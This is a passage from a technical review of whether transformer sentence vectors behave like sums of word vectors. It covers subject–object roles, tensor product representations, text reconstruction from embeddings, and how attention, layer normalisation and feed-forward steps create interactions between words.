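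For sentences such as "The person moves a lamp", the correlation was 0.301 for verbs, 0.185 for objects and 0.113 for subjects. For a random verb that didn't occur in the sentence, it was 0.017. Verbs also had the highest correlation in the other three sentence types, which lacked an object or included adjectives. Lepori and McCoy note that this fits dependency grammar, where the main verb is the head of the sentence, but they have no explanation for why the correlation is higher for objects than for subjects. The vocabulary may be responsible, since each slot had its own ten words, and in the published examples the subjects are people while the objects are things. If the ten things differ from one another more than the ten people do, objects will appear more important regardless of their grammatical role.

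Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, used the same nouns in both slots. They generated 672 sentences of the form "The cat quickly chases the robot", computed the cosine for each of the 225,456 pairs, and ran a regression to estimate how much each shared element raises it. Two of their encoders, based on the BERT relatives MPNet and DistilRoBERTa, had further training on more than a billion sentence pairs. For comparison they averaged the token vectors of the larger BERT without such training. The coefficients are in standard deviations of the cosine, relative to pairs with no noun in common:

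| Shared by the two sentences | MPNet | DistilRoBERTa | BERT, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Verb | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Subject only | 1.44 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
| Object only | 1.31 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| One noun, in different roles | 1.27–1.37 | 1.40–1.42 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Both nouns, same roles | 2.98 | 3.08 | 1.60 |
| Both nouns, roles swapped | 2.85 | 2.98 | 1.39 |

In the two sentence-trained encoders, a shared subject or object raises the similarity of two sentences about two to three times as much as a shared verb. In averaged BERT, subject, verb and object have nearly equal weight. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that similarity in the trained encoders depends mainly on which participants appear, and hardly at all on which participant does what.

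Training is the more likely explanation for the dominance of nouns, because the sentences and the measure were the same for all three encoders. The comparison does not fully isolate training, however, since the trained encoders also started from different networks. Nikolaev and Padó suggest that the training pairs, which include Reddit conversations and duplicate questions, tend to mention the same people and things while the actions vary. An encoder trained on such pairs would learn to emphasise nouns. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training data.

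Pooling may explain why verbs have the most influence in Lepori and McCoy's results but not in averaged BERT. Averaging gives every token's vector equal weight, even if the token carries little meaning, while the [CLS] vector can draw on tokens selectively. In a related test on sentences without an object, a shared punctuation mark raised the similarity of averaged BERT vectors by 0.84, more than a shared verb did (0.58). However, the two studies also differ in BERT size, vocabulary and measure, and Nikolaev and Padó left out [CLS] vectors because those vectors gave poor results. Separating the two causes would require computing both kinds of pooling, before and after similarity training, on the same set of sentences.

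Subjects and objects affect sentence similarity as much as they do partly because they are nouns. In sentences such as "Abandoning the project was a big mistake", the subject is built on a verb form ("abandoning") and the predicate contains a noun ("mistake"). With MPNet, sharing the verb in the subject raised the similarity by 0.82, less than sharing the predicate noun (0.99) or the object noun (1.01).

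The coefficients also allow a rough estimate, which Nikolaev and Padó did not make, of the cosine between a noun's subject vector and its object vector. If the sentence vectors are role-indexed sums, a noun that is the subject of both sentences adds the squared length of $x_{\text{subj}}(w)$ to their dot product. A noun that is the subject of one sentence and the object of the other adds $x_{\text{subj}}(w)\cdot x_{\text{obj}}(w)$. Dividing the swapped-role coefficient by the matching-role coefficient therefore approximates this cosine, after removal of what all nouns share. The result is 0.96 for MPNet, 0.97 for DistilRoBERTa and 0.87 for averaged BERT. The rows with only one shared noun give almost the same values (0.96, 0.97 and 0.85).

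So a noun contributes nearly the same vector in both roles, and similarity training seems to have made the two even more alike. This makes role-indexed and plain sums hard to tell apart by overall fit. If the cosine between a noun's two vectors is 0.96, a plain sum that uses their midpoint loses only about 2% of the variation due to nouns. At 0.87, it loses between 6% and 7%.

In longer sentences, too, which verb goes with which noun has little effect on the sentence vector. Nikolaev and Padó generated sentences in which a man does three things to three animals, and tested whether two sentences have more similar vectors when they share a whole phrase such as "chases the wombat" than when they share "chases" and "wombat" separately. Adding shared phrases to their regression increased the explained variation by less than 0.1 percentage points. With verbs that take two objects, as in "The cat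 quickly shows the dog to the rat", the number of nouns in matching positions mattered almost as little for the trained encoders.

### How to bind a word to a role

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, proposed in 1990, stores words together with their roles in a single vector. Each word has a vector $f$, called the filler, and each role has a vector $r$. To bind a word to its role, we multiply each number in $f$ by each number in $r$ and arrange the products in a table, written $f\otimes r$. We then add the tables for all the words and write out the sum row by row as one long vector.

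Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "man" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0.96, 0.28). These numbers are invented. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, "The dog bit the man" becomes

$$\text{dog}\otimes\text{subj}+\text{man}\otimes\text{obj}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.96&0.28\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.96&0.28\end{pmatrix}$$

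and "The man bit the dog" becomes

$$\text{man}\otimes\text{subj}+\text{dog}\otimes\text{obj}=\begin{pmatrix}0.96&0.28\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

As long vectors, the two tables have a cosine of 0.96, which is also the cosine between the two role vectors. The reason is that the dot product of two bound words splits into a word part and a role part:

$$(f\otimes r)\cdot(f'\otimes r')=(f\cdot f')\,(r\cdot r')$$

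If the role vectors were identical, the representation would be a plain sum and the two example sentences would have a cosine of 1. If the role vectors were at right angles, each role would have its own block of coordinates and the cosine would be 0.

Even with a cosine of 0.96, we can recover the subject exactly. The vector $u=(1,-24/7)$ has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, so multiplying the first table by $u$ gives (1, 0), or "dog", and multiplying the second gives (0, 1), or "man". Such a vector exists whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Reversed sentences can therefore have a high cosine even when their vectors still encode who bit whom. But the recovery is sensitive to errors, because the factor of −24/7 more than triples any error in the second column.

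To compare this representation with a real encoder, researchers add a learned matrix $W$ and a constant $b$, so that the result can have the encoder's number of coordinates:

$$s\approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\!\left(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\right)+b$$

The symbol vec means writing out the table as a list. The contribution of "dog" as subject is $W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{dog}}\otimes r_{\text{subj}})$, which is the same whatever the verb and object are. The tensor product representation is therefore a role-indexed sum with the added restriction that one linear map turns every word's filler into its subject vector and another turns every filler into its object vector. Unlike a role-indexed sum with unrestricted vectors, it would let a researcher predict the contribution of "dog" as object after seeing it only as subject, provided that other nouns had occurred in both roles.

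### Fits to digits, sentences and BERT

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to fit these representations to an existing encoder. The researcher chooses a role scheme, such as counting positions from the left, and the method learns the role vectors and the other components that best reproduce the encoder's vectors. If every word has the same role, the scheme is a bag of words, or plain sum.

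The first experiments used small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and were trained to reproduce up to six digits. The test was whether a network's unchanged decoder still returned the right digits when the fitted representation replaced the encoder. It did more than 99% of the time when each role combined the position from the left with the position from the right. Using only positions from the left gave 87%, and a bag of words gave 0%. When the network's task was to sort the digits, a bag of words reached 89% and the best scheme only 92%, because sorting doesn't require the original order and the network had largely discarded it.

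The sentence encoders of that time resembled the sorting network. McCoy and colleagues fitted four of them, all older than BERT, and divided each error by the same method's error on random vectors. For InferSent, a recurrent encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the relative error was 0.19 with a bag of words and 0.16 with the best scheme. The gap was larger for an encoder that built its vectors along a parse tree (0.27 against 0.17). Carefully chosen sentence analogies revealed some sensitivity to structure in all four, but they suspected that a bag of words plus some incomplete structural information would describe the encoders well. They suggested that the training tasks might not depend enough on sentence structure.

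Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, applied the method to the [CLS] vectors of the smaller BERT. One of their schemes assigns each word its position in the parse tree. In "The dog bit the man", "dog" is the right branch of the left branch, and "man" is at the end of three right branches, so the scheme distinguishes subject from object. The average squared errors at the last layer were:

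| Role scheme | Error |
|---|---|
| Position in the parse tree | 0.0278 |
| Position from the left | 0.0305 |
| Positions from both ends | 0.0334 |
| Position from the right | 0.0339 |
| Position in a random tree | 0.0340 |
| Bag of words | 0.0348 |

Parse trees gave the lowest error from the fifth layer onwards, and Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT implicitly composes sentences in a tree-like way. Random trees, which serve as a control, also provide many different roles but barely improve on the bag of words, so the gain from real parse trees must come from the grammar they encode. The gain is modest, a 20% reduction in error at the last layer. The errors are also in raw units, so we can't tell how much of the total variation any of the schemes explains.

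Word order is nevertheless easy to detect in BERT's [CLS] vectors. Jawahar and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped. With vectors from the last layer, it was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, ran an experiment that was not possible with the thousand sentences. Their sentences follow the pattern "the actor will see the chef", with five verbs and 77 occupations that can each be subject or object. A tensor product representation explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of all three embedding models they tested: a version of ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, and two models from Google and Alibaba. It explained over 60% for three general-purpose language models, where they used the vector at the full stop.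 They suggest that the fit is looser for these models because they were not explicitly trained to make that vector represent a sentence.

A score above 90% is strong evidence for a sum. It is weaker evidence that the sum needs a different vector for each role a word can have, because a plain sum might score almost as well if nouns in these models have subject and object vectors as similar as MPNet's. Zhang and McCoy provide better evidence. They trained linear classifiers to identify the subject, verb and object from the sentence vector. If the vector contained only the set of words, a classifier could only guess which of the two occupations was the subject. The classifiers had high accuracy for every model and every role, so the vectors do contain role information, though it may be a small part of them.

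Zhang and McCoy also compared how replacing one subject with another changes the vectors of different sentences. In their ModernBERT example, the average cosine between these changes was 0.89, whereas an exact role-indexed sum would give 1. Subtracting the vectors cancels any part that all sentence vectors share, so that part doesn't inflate this figure as it does ordinary cosines. If the changes deviate from their average in unrelated ways, about 11% of a change's squared length depends on the rest of the sentence.

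Sentences of this kind would permit a stricter test of the role difference itself. Fix the verb, and write $s(a,b)$ for the sentence with subject $a$ and object $b$. A role-indexed sum implies that for any three nouns

$$[s(a,b)-s(b,a)]+[s(b,c)-s(c,b)]+[s(c,a)-s(a,c)]=0$$

because each noun's $d(w)$ occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the total were far from zero, the effect of reversing a sentence would depend on the particular pair of nouns. That might happen with "dog", "man" and "bit", for example, if the vector reflects how unusual it is for a man to bite a dog.

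### Grammatical subjects and agents

In "The man was bitten by the dog", the man is the grammatical subject, but the dog does the biting. Linguists call the one who acts the agent and the one acted upon the patient. Zhang and McCoy's sentences are all active, so the subject is always the agent and comes first. A classifier that identifies the subject might rely on position alone.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and its reversal, "The author saved the lawyer". The passive describes the same event with different grammar, while the reversal keeps the grammar but changes the event. They tested BERT and three text-generating models, all without further training. People's similarity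 ratings reflected who did what to whom, but similarity in the models reflected the grammar and not whether agent and patient had swapped. Averaging the token vectors instead of using the [CLS] or full-stop vector made no qualitative difference.

A plain sum would produce much the same pattern, since the reversed sentence has the same words as the original and the passive adds "was" and "by". Denning and colleagues also looked for agent and patient information in subsets of the numbers in each vector, but found little. Some of the models' attention mechanisms did track the roles robustly in both active and passive sentences. So the network can represent who did what without that information having much influence on the sentence vector.

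This doesn't contradict the results from Zhang and McCoy's classifiers. A classifier can read "the first noun is 'lawyer'" from a sentence vector even if active and passive sentences don't share a representation of "the lawyer is the agent". The embedding models in the 2026 study were also trained to produce sentence vectors, unlike the models in the 2025 study. Applying the active-passive test to the newer embedding models would allow a direct comparison.

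Sentence-trained encoders from before 2024 did poorly on role changes. Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024), in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, collected human similarity ratings for 2,800 sentence pairs. The 1,735 pairs in the difficult portion are mostly of two kinds. Some exchange words, as in "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help". Others add details to a sentence without changing its core. Fodor and colleagues computed the rank correlation between human ratings and each model's similarities:

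| Method | Ordinary pairs | Difficult pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors | 0.800 | −0.291 |
| SBERT (MPNet version) | 0.866 | 0.145 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.890 | 0.184 |
| DefSent | 0.868 | 0.494 |
| Static vectors compared role by role | 0.652 | 0.647 |

DefSent is an encoder trained to match words with their dictionary definitions. Fodor and colleagues could not say exactly why this training helped. For the role-by-role method, they used a parser to find the agent, verb, patient and other roles, corrected its mistakes by hand, and averaged the static word vectors within each role. They then compared agent with agent, verb with verb and so on, and took a weighted average of the similarities.

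A weighted average of similarities within roles is the same as a dot product between two long vectors in which every role has its own block of coordinates. Apart from a rule for sentences whose roles don't match, this method is therefore a tensor product representation with orthogonal role vectors. Its success shows that an additive vector can capture much of people's sensitivity to roles if it keeps the roles far enough apart, so the encoders' low scores do not show that addition is the obstacle.

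Those scores also measure more than sensitivity to roles. People considered a sentence with added details quite similar to the original, whereas extra words lower the cosine between averaged word vectors. Some of the exchanges turned nouns into verbs and verbs into nouns. For example, "paid for the project" became "projected increased pay". The correlation of 0.145 reflects all these differences together, so the correlation for subject–object reversals alone could be higher or lower.

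Further training can make an encoder more sensitive to such changes. After Fodor and colleagues trained SBERT on a random sample of the whole collection, its correlation on the remaining pairs was about 0.8 or more. When they trained it only on ordinary pairs, its correlation on the difficult pairs rose to just 0.4. This agrees with the digit experiments, where networks retained order only if their task required it.

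*Sentence Smith* (2025) offers a way to extend role-swap tests beyond handwritten sentences. It converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, swaps two nodes, such as the snake and the tiger in an attack, and generates a new sentence from the altered graph. Such tests could show whether encoders that do well on fixed templates also distinguish roles in more varied text.

### Recovering the text from the vector

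If a sentence vector were a plain sum of word vectors, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would have the same vector. Attempts to reconstruct text from vectors can therefore provide evidence about whether the vectors encode word order, although their usual purpose is to find out whether stored vectors expose private information.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a network to guess the text behind a vector and then correct its guess repeatedly. Each round encodes the current guess, compares the result with the target vector, and proposes a revision that should bring the two closer. They tested the method on GTR-base, a sentence encoder built on Google's T5 network, using passages of 32 tokens. None of the first guesses was exactly right, but after 50 rounds of correction that tracked several candidate texts at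 once, 92% of the reconstructions matched the original text exactly. For an OpenAI encoder of the time, the rate was 60.9% on passages of similar length and 8% on passages averaging 81 tokens.

Recovering 32 tokens in exactly the right order would be very difficult from a bag of words. But the reconstructing network has also learned what English text usually looks like. Given only "dog", "man", "bit" and two articles, it could output "The dog bit the man" and be right most of the time. The experiment would be more conclusive about word roles if the texts included many pairs of equally plausible sentences in which two nouns, such as "lawyer" and "author", swap roles.

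Newer commercial encoders also allow exact recovery. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method with at most five rounds of correction and a single candidate. For texts of 60 to 80 characters encoded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, ignoring capitalisation. Repeated phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health questions easier. In the same test, they recovered only 11.1% and 14.8% from GTR-base vectors, so the lighter search and the different texts, rather than less information in the newer vectors, must account for much of the drop from 92%.

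Morris and colleagues also added random noise to the vectors. Noise that reduced search performance by only 2% cut the reconstructions' overlap with the original text, measured in words and short phrases, to 13% of its earlier value. Search evidently relies on large differences between vectors, while exact wording depends on much smaller ones. The near-identical subject and object vectors suggest that role information also depends on small differences. If so, the vector for "The dog bit the man" could allow a precise reconstruction of the sentence and still have a cosine close to 1 with the vector for "The man bit the dog."

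## How attention and the other layers make one word's contribution depend on the rest

The average of BERT's starting vectors is an exact sum of word contributions, so any interaction between words in the finished sentence vector must arise in the layers. Every layer performs the same few operations, some of which cannot create interactions. We can therefore find every source of interaction by examining one layer, but measuring how much each source contributes is harder.

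### One layer, step by step

Let $h_i$ be the vector at position $i$ when it enters a layer. The attention step multiplies it by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i=W_Qh_i,\qquad k_i=W_Kh_i,\qquad v_i=W_Vh_i$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ is a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

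$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query, which is 64 in the smaller BERT. The result at position $i$ is the weighted average of all the values, $\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$.

The smaller BERT does this 12 times in parallel in every layer, and each of the 12 copies, called heads, has its own matrices. A further matrix $W_O$ in each head turns the result back into a vector of 768 numbers, and the layer adds up the heads. If $M^{h}$ stands for the product of $W_O$ and $W_V$ in head $h$, the output of the attention step is

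$$a_i=\sum_{h}\sum_j\alpha^{h}_{ij}\,M^{h}h_j$$

(The formulas for attention leave out the biases, which are learned constants that BERT adds along the way.)

A residual connection then adds the original vector, giving $y_i=h_i+a_i$, so the attention step modifies the vector at each position without replacing it. Next comes layer normalisation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(y)=\gamma\odot\frac{y-\mu(y)}{\sigma(y)}+\beta$$

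The numbers $\mu(y)$ and $\sigma(y)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 768 entries of $y$. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

The last operation is the feed-forward step, which processes each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FF}(z)=W_2\,g(W_1z+b_1)+b_2$$

$W_1$ expands the vector to 3,072 entries, $g$ changes each entry separately, and $W_2$ reduces the vector back to 768 entries. BERT's $g$ is a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with 0. A second residual connection and a second layer normalisation complete the layer.

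### With fixed weights, attention is a sum

Suppose the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ were the same for all sentences of a given length. In the first layer, $h_j$ contains only the word at position $j$ and its position vector, so every term $\alpha_{ij}M h_j$ would depend on one word. The average over the $n$ positions would be

$$\frac1n\sum_i a_i=\frac1n\sum_j\sum_h c^{h}_j\,M^{h}h_j,\qquad c^{h}_j=\sum_i\alpha^{h}_{ij}$$

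where $c^{h}_j$ is the total weight on position $j$ in head $h$. In sentences where position determines role, such as the thousand sentences that Guo and colleagues tested, this is a role-indexed sum.

It is also a tensor product representation, apart from a constant for each position, with the 12 totals for a position as its role vector. Because each head has its own matrix, moving "dog" from the subject position to the object position changes the word's contribution by a vector that depends on "dog". Attention can therefore encode who bit whom even if its weights don't depend on the words.

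### Where the interactions come from

In the real network, the weights depend on the words. The effect is visible with only two tokens, each of which is a single number, either 1 or 2. Let the query, key and value of a token all equal the number itself, so that the score of two tokens is their product, and average the two outputs to get the "sentence vector" $f$. For the tokens 1 and 2, the attention step gives:

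| Token at this position | Weight on the 1 | Weight on the 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 1.731 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 1.881 |

The average output is 1.806, and reversing the tokens doesn't change it. Two equal tokens simply return their own value, so $f(1,1)=1$ and $f(2,2)=2$. The interaction contrast is

$$f(1,1)-f(1,2)-f(2,1)+f(2,2)=1-1.806-1.806+2=-0.612$$

With uniform attention, where every weight is 0.5, both mixed pairs give 1.5 and the contrast is 0, so the words do not interact. The contrast is also 0 if the weights are always 0.3 for the first token and 0.7 for the second, even though word order then changes the output, with $f(1,2)$ equal to 1.7 and $f(2,1)$ equal to 1.3. The word-dependent weights in this example produce interaction but give the same output in either order, so sensitivity to word order and interaction between words are separate properties.

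The best sum explains 84% of the variation among the four outputs of the original example. Adding the residual connection raises this to about 96% but leaves the contrast at −0.612, so the interaction stays the same size but accounts for a smaller share of the variation.

The softmax denominator itself makes words interact. Without it, each term in the first layer's attention output would depend on at most two words, and three words could not interact. But the denominator includes the scores of all the tokens. If the scores at the position of "cat" are 0 for "cat" itself, 1 for "sat" and 1 for "mat", then the weight on "sat" is 0.42, ignoring the other tokens. If "mat" is replaced by an object with a score of 3, the weight on "sat" falls to 0.11, although the subject and verb are the same.

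In layer normalisation, subtracting the mean preserves additivity, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but dividing by the standard deviation makes each part's contribution depend on the others. Suppose a vector is the sum of a "cat" part, whose entries have a standard deviation of 12, and a verb part that is uncorrelated with it. If the verb part has a standard deviation of 9, the whole vector has a standard deviation of 15, but if the verb part has 16, the whole has 20. After the division, the "cat" part is a quarter shorter with the second verb than with the first. Its direction at that position doesn't change, but the layer scales different positions by different amounts, so the direction of the pooled vector can change.

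The remaining source is the function $g$ in the feed-forward step. Consider one of the 3,072 entries, and suppose that "cat" adds 3 to it, "dog" 1, "sat" −1 and "slept" −4. If $g$ replaces negative numbers with 0, the four combinations give:

| | sat | slept |
|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 2 | 0 |
| **dog** | 0 | 0 |

Applying $g$ changes the contrast from 0 to 2. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, say that earlier analyses left out the feed-forward step because the distributive law fails in this way. The step handles one position at a time, so it can only combine words that attention has already mixed into the same vector. Attention with fixed weights would be enough to mix them.

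From the second layer on, these effects compound. The vector $h_j$ already depends on the whole sentence when it enters the layer, so even a fixed attention weight would multiply a vector that contains information from other words as well as word $j$.

### An exact sum of network terms

BERT's output vectors are nonetheless exact sums of a different kind. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, write the output vector at each position as

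$$h=h_{\text{input}}+h_{\text{attention}}+h_{\text{feed-forward}}+h_{\text{bias}}$$

The derivation uses the residual connections. Each attention or feed-forward step adds its output to a running vector, and a layer normalisation then rescales everything in that vector. One can follow each addition to the top of the network by applying all the later rescalings to it. For the starting vector $h_0$ this gives

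$$h_{\text{input}}=\frac{\gamma_1\odot\gamma_2\odot\dots\odot\gamma_{24}}{\sigma_1\,\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_{24}}\odot h_0$$

with one factor for each of the 24 attention and feed-forward steps in the smaller BERT. (BERT also normalises once before the first layer.) The attention term collects the outputs of all the attention steps in the same way, and the feed-forward term those of all the feed-forward steps. The bias term collects the learned constants and the subtracted means. When Mickus, Paperno and Constant added up the four terms, the result matched BERT's own vectors to within $10^{-7}$.

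They calculated each term's share by taking its dot product with the whole vector and dividing by the squared length of the whole vector, so the four shares add up to 1. They measured the shares on 10,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The input term has the largest share at first but only 0.045 at the last layer. The attention term never averages more than 0.3 at any layer, while the feed-forward term has 0.4 or more at most layers. The bias term accounts for up to 23% of the output vector. The biases push all the vectors towards the same region, so they are probably one source of the shared offset that inflates cosines between BERT vectors.

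A term with a large share isn't necessarily important for meaning. The feed-forward outputs pass through fewer normalisations than the attention outputs of the same layer, which probably affects their size. The feed-forward term was the most useful of the four for predicting masked words. The attention term was best for deciding which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses, and leaving out the feed-forward term improved the results on that task.

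The four-term sum has no direct bearing on additivity, because its terms correspond to parts of the network, and each term can depend on every word in the sentence. In the two-token example with a residual connection, the output for 1 and 2 is exactly 1.5 from the input plus 1.806 from attention, but the attention term contains the entire interaction of −0.612. Even the input term, which starts from a single word's vector, is divided in turn by 24 standard deviations that depend on the rest of the sentence. Mickus, Paperno and Constant warn that the terms are not independent of one another. They found that the best linear approximation of a feed-forward step left 30% to 60% of the variance in its output unexplained, depending on the layer.

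The decomposition could still help to locate interactions. The contrast of a sum is the sum of the contrasts, so for "cat", "dog", "sat" and "slept" one could calculate how much of the interaction is in each of the decomposition's four terms. This would show where the interaction enters the running vector, which may not be where it began, because a feed-forward step can pass on an interaction that an earlier attention step created.

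Researchers now use similar sums to study much larger models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the contributions of the attention and feed-forward steps in Llama 3.1 70B, a text-generating model, and found that they become much smaller, relative to the running vector, from about the middle of the network until the last few layers. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) splits each layer's update in the Pythia models into the same two parts. Llama normalises only the input to each step, not the running vector itself, so a word's starting vector stays unchanged in the sum until the final normalisation. The other terms still depend on context, as they do in BERT.

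### How much of a token's vector comes from its context

A more direct approach splits each token's vector into contributions from the tokens of the sentence. Early studies used attention weights to measure these contributions. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues objected that a large weight may multiply a very short vector, and proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead.

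Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the measure to the residual connection and the layer normalisation that follows attention. They split the resulting vector into a part from the token's own position and a part from all other positions, and divided the length of the context part by the sum of the two lengths. For the smaller BERT, the average context share depends heavily on how much of the layer the measure includes:

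| What the measure includes | Context share |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors | 85.2% |
| The same, with the residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, with layer normalisation too | 18.8% |

The large drop comes from the residual connection, which passes on much longer vectors than attention produces. The context share was 15% in the larger BERT and 37% in a tiny version with few layers. Individual values in the smaller BERT ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. Masked tokens received relatively large amounts of context in the middle and later layers.

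The 18.8% share is for a single layer. If every layer preserved 81.2% of a token's own part, about 8% would remain after 12 layers. This estimate is rough, because the parts can cancel or reinforce each other and it ignores the feed-forward steps. But it shows how the final vectors can depend heavily on context even though each layer mixes in only a little.

Tokens can also mix without interacting. In the two-token example, uniform attention takes half of each output from the other token, but the interaction is still zero. If a layer moves part of the "cat" vector to the position of "sat", mean pooling still includes it because it weights every position equally. A high context share is therefore compatible with a perfect sum, and interactions can occur even when the share is low.

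Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) included the feed-forward step in their analysis. They calculated how much each token contributed to every other token before and after each operation, and measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two sets of contributions. In the smaller BERT, the average change was 0.21 for the feed-forward step and 0.27 for the layer normalisation after it. The feed-forward step had its largest effects in layers 3 and 9 to 11. It tended to strengthen connections between the pieces of one word and between the words of a fixed expression, where a sum of separate contributions is least plausible. The surrounding residual connection and normalisation partly cancelled these effects.

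Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, carry such a division through the whole network. At every layer, their method represents the vector at position $i$ as a sum with one part for each input token $k$:

$$h_i=\sum_k h_{i\leftarrow k}$$

DecompX passes the parts through a layer using the attention weights and the standard deviation that BERT computed for this sentence. In the feed-forward step, it multiplies all the parts of an entry by the same slope, the output of $g$ divided by its input. Biases belong to no word, so DecompX uses a separate formula to distribute them among the parts according to each part's length and how well it aligns with the bias. The parts always add up to BERT's actual vector.

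The word contributions in this sum change with the rest of the sentence, whereas additivity requires them to be fixed. In the two-token example, the same procedure assigns a token of value 1 a contribution of 0.5 when the other token is also 1, but only 0.194 when the other token is 2. The two parts add up exactly in each case because the procedure recalculates them for each sentence. In the feed-forward example, the 3 from "cat" stays 3 beside "sat", where the slope is 1, and becomes 0 beside "slept", where the slope is 0.

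DecompX was designed to show which words pushed a classifier towards its decision on a given text. On standard tests of whether such explanations match the model's behaviour, it did consistently better than earlier methods. A test of additivity would instead measure how much the part of the sentence vector attributed to "cat" varies across the hundred sentences containing "cat". If the parts hardly varied for any word, the sentence vectors would be close to sums of word vectors. Large variation would be weaker evidence against additivity, because changes in different words' parts could cancel out.

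### Networks with constant attention

Another way to test how much word-dependent weights matter is to remove them. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention weights with their average over a collection of texts. The vectors still mix, but in the same proportions for every input. They did this to BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes. They left the rest of the network unchanged and trained a small classifier on its token vectors for each of six tasks.

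With all the heads replaced, performance fell by 8% on average. Replacing half of them made little or no difference in most cases. The results for the smaller RoBERTa show where the loss occurs. In the last column, every token receives only its own value, so that no mixing takes place:

| Task | Ordinary attention | Average weights | No mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
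| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Classifying sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Mixing words with fixed weights works as well as attention for labelling parts of speech and provides most of attention's benefit for finding names. The paraphrase scores are uninformative because some of the modified models did little better than always giving the more common answer. Scores fell by a third for judging grammaticality, which depends most directly on how words combine. The average drop of 8% therefore understates how much word-dependent weights matter for tasks where one would expect words to interact.

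Performance also fell more on predicting masked words than on the six tasks. Log perplexity, a measure of error, rose by 1 to 1.5 from about 2 in the smaller models. Hassid and colleagues suspected that this happened because the models had specialised in that task during training and could not adapt to the change, not because the task needs word-dependent attention. In support, they reported that the log perplexity of ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, rose by only 0.44 from a much worse starting point.

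Later experiments trained models with fixed attention from the beginning, so the rest of the network could adapt to it. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, did this with text-generating models of about 500 million parameters. On seven language-understanding tasks, the models with fixed attention retained over 92% of the ordinary model's average accuracy. That figure overstates their performance, because the ordinary model averaged only 51.9% and guessing gives about 40%. The fixed-attention models kept between two-thirds and five-sixths of the ordinary model's gain over guessing. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text was 79 to 85, about double the ordinary model's 38. When asked to predict the last word of a passage, they were right about 1% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary model. A lack of adaptation cannot explain these losses, so predicting words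 seems to need attention weights that depend on the words, at least in models that generate text from left to right.

But the effect of replacing heads also depends on whether the model can adapt. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, replaced the quarter of heads whose weights varied least between inputs in a small text-generating model. This raised perplexity by 8.2% when done after training, but by only 0.77% when done halfway through. Replacing half of the heads halfway through training raised it by 2.5%. Many heads therefore follow nearly fixed patterns, and the heads replaced without harm in Hassid's experiment were probably of this kind. Hassid and colleagues found that about 90% of their average patterns put much of the weight on the token itself or its neighbours.

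Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, gave a model random mixing proportions that never changed. It classified the sentiment of reviews slightly better than the ordinary model (92.6% against 90.6%) and learned to add ten-digit numbers. But when it had to find the value that belonged to a given key in a list of pairs, it was right only 11% of the time, while the ordinary model was always right. Another version, whose query and key matrices were random and untrained but whose mixing proportions still depended on the input, scored 97% on this task. Evidently, retrieval requires mixing proportions that depend on the tokens, and training the query and key matrices adds little.

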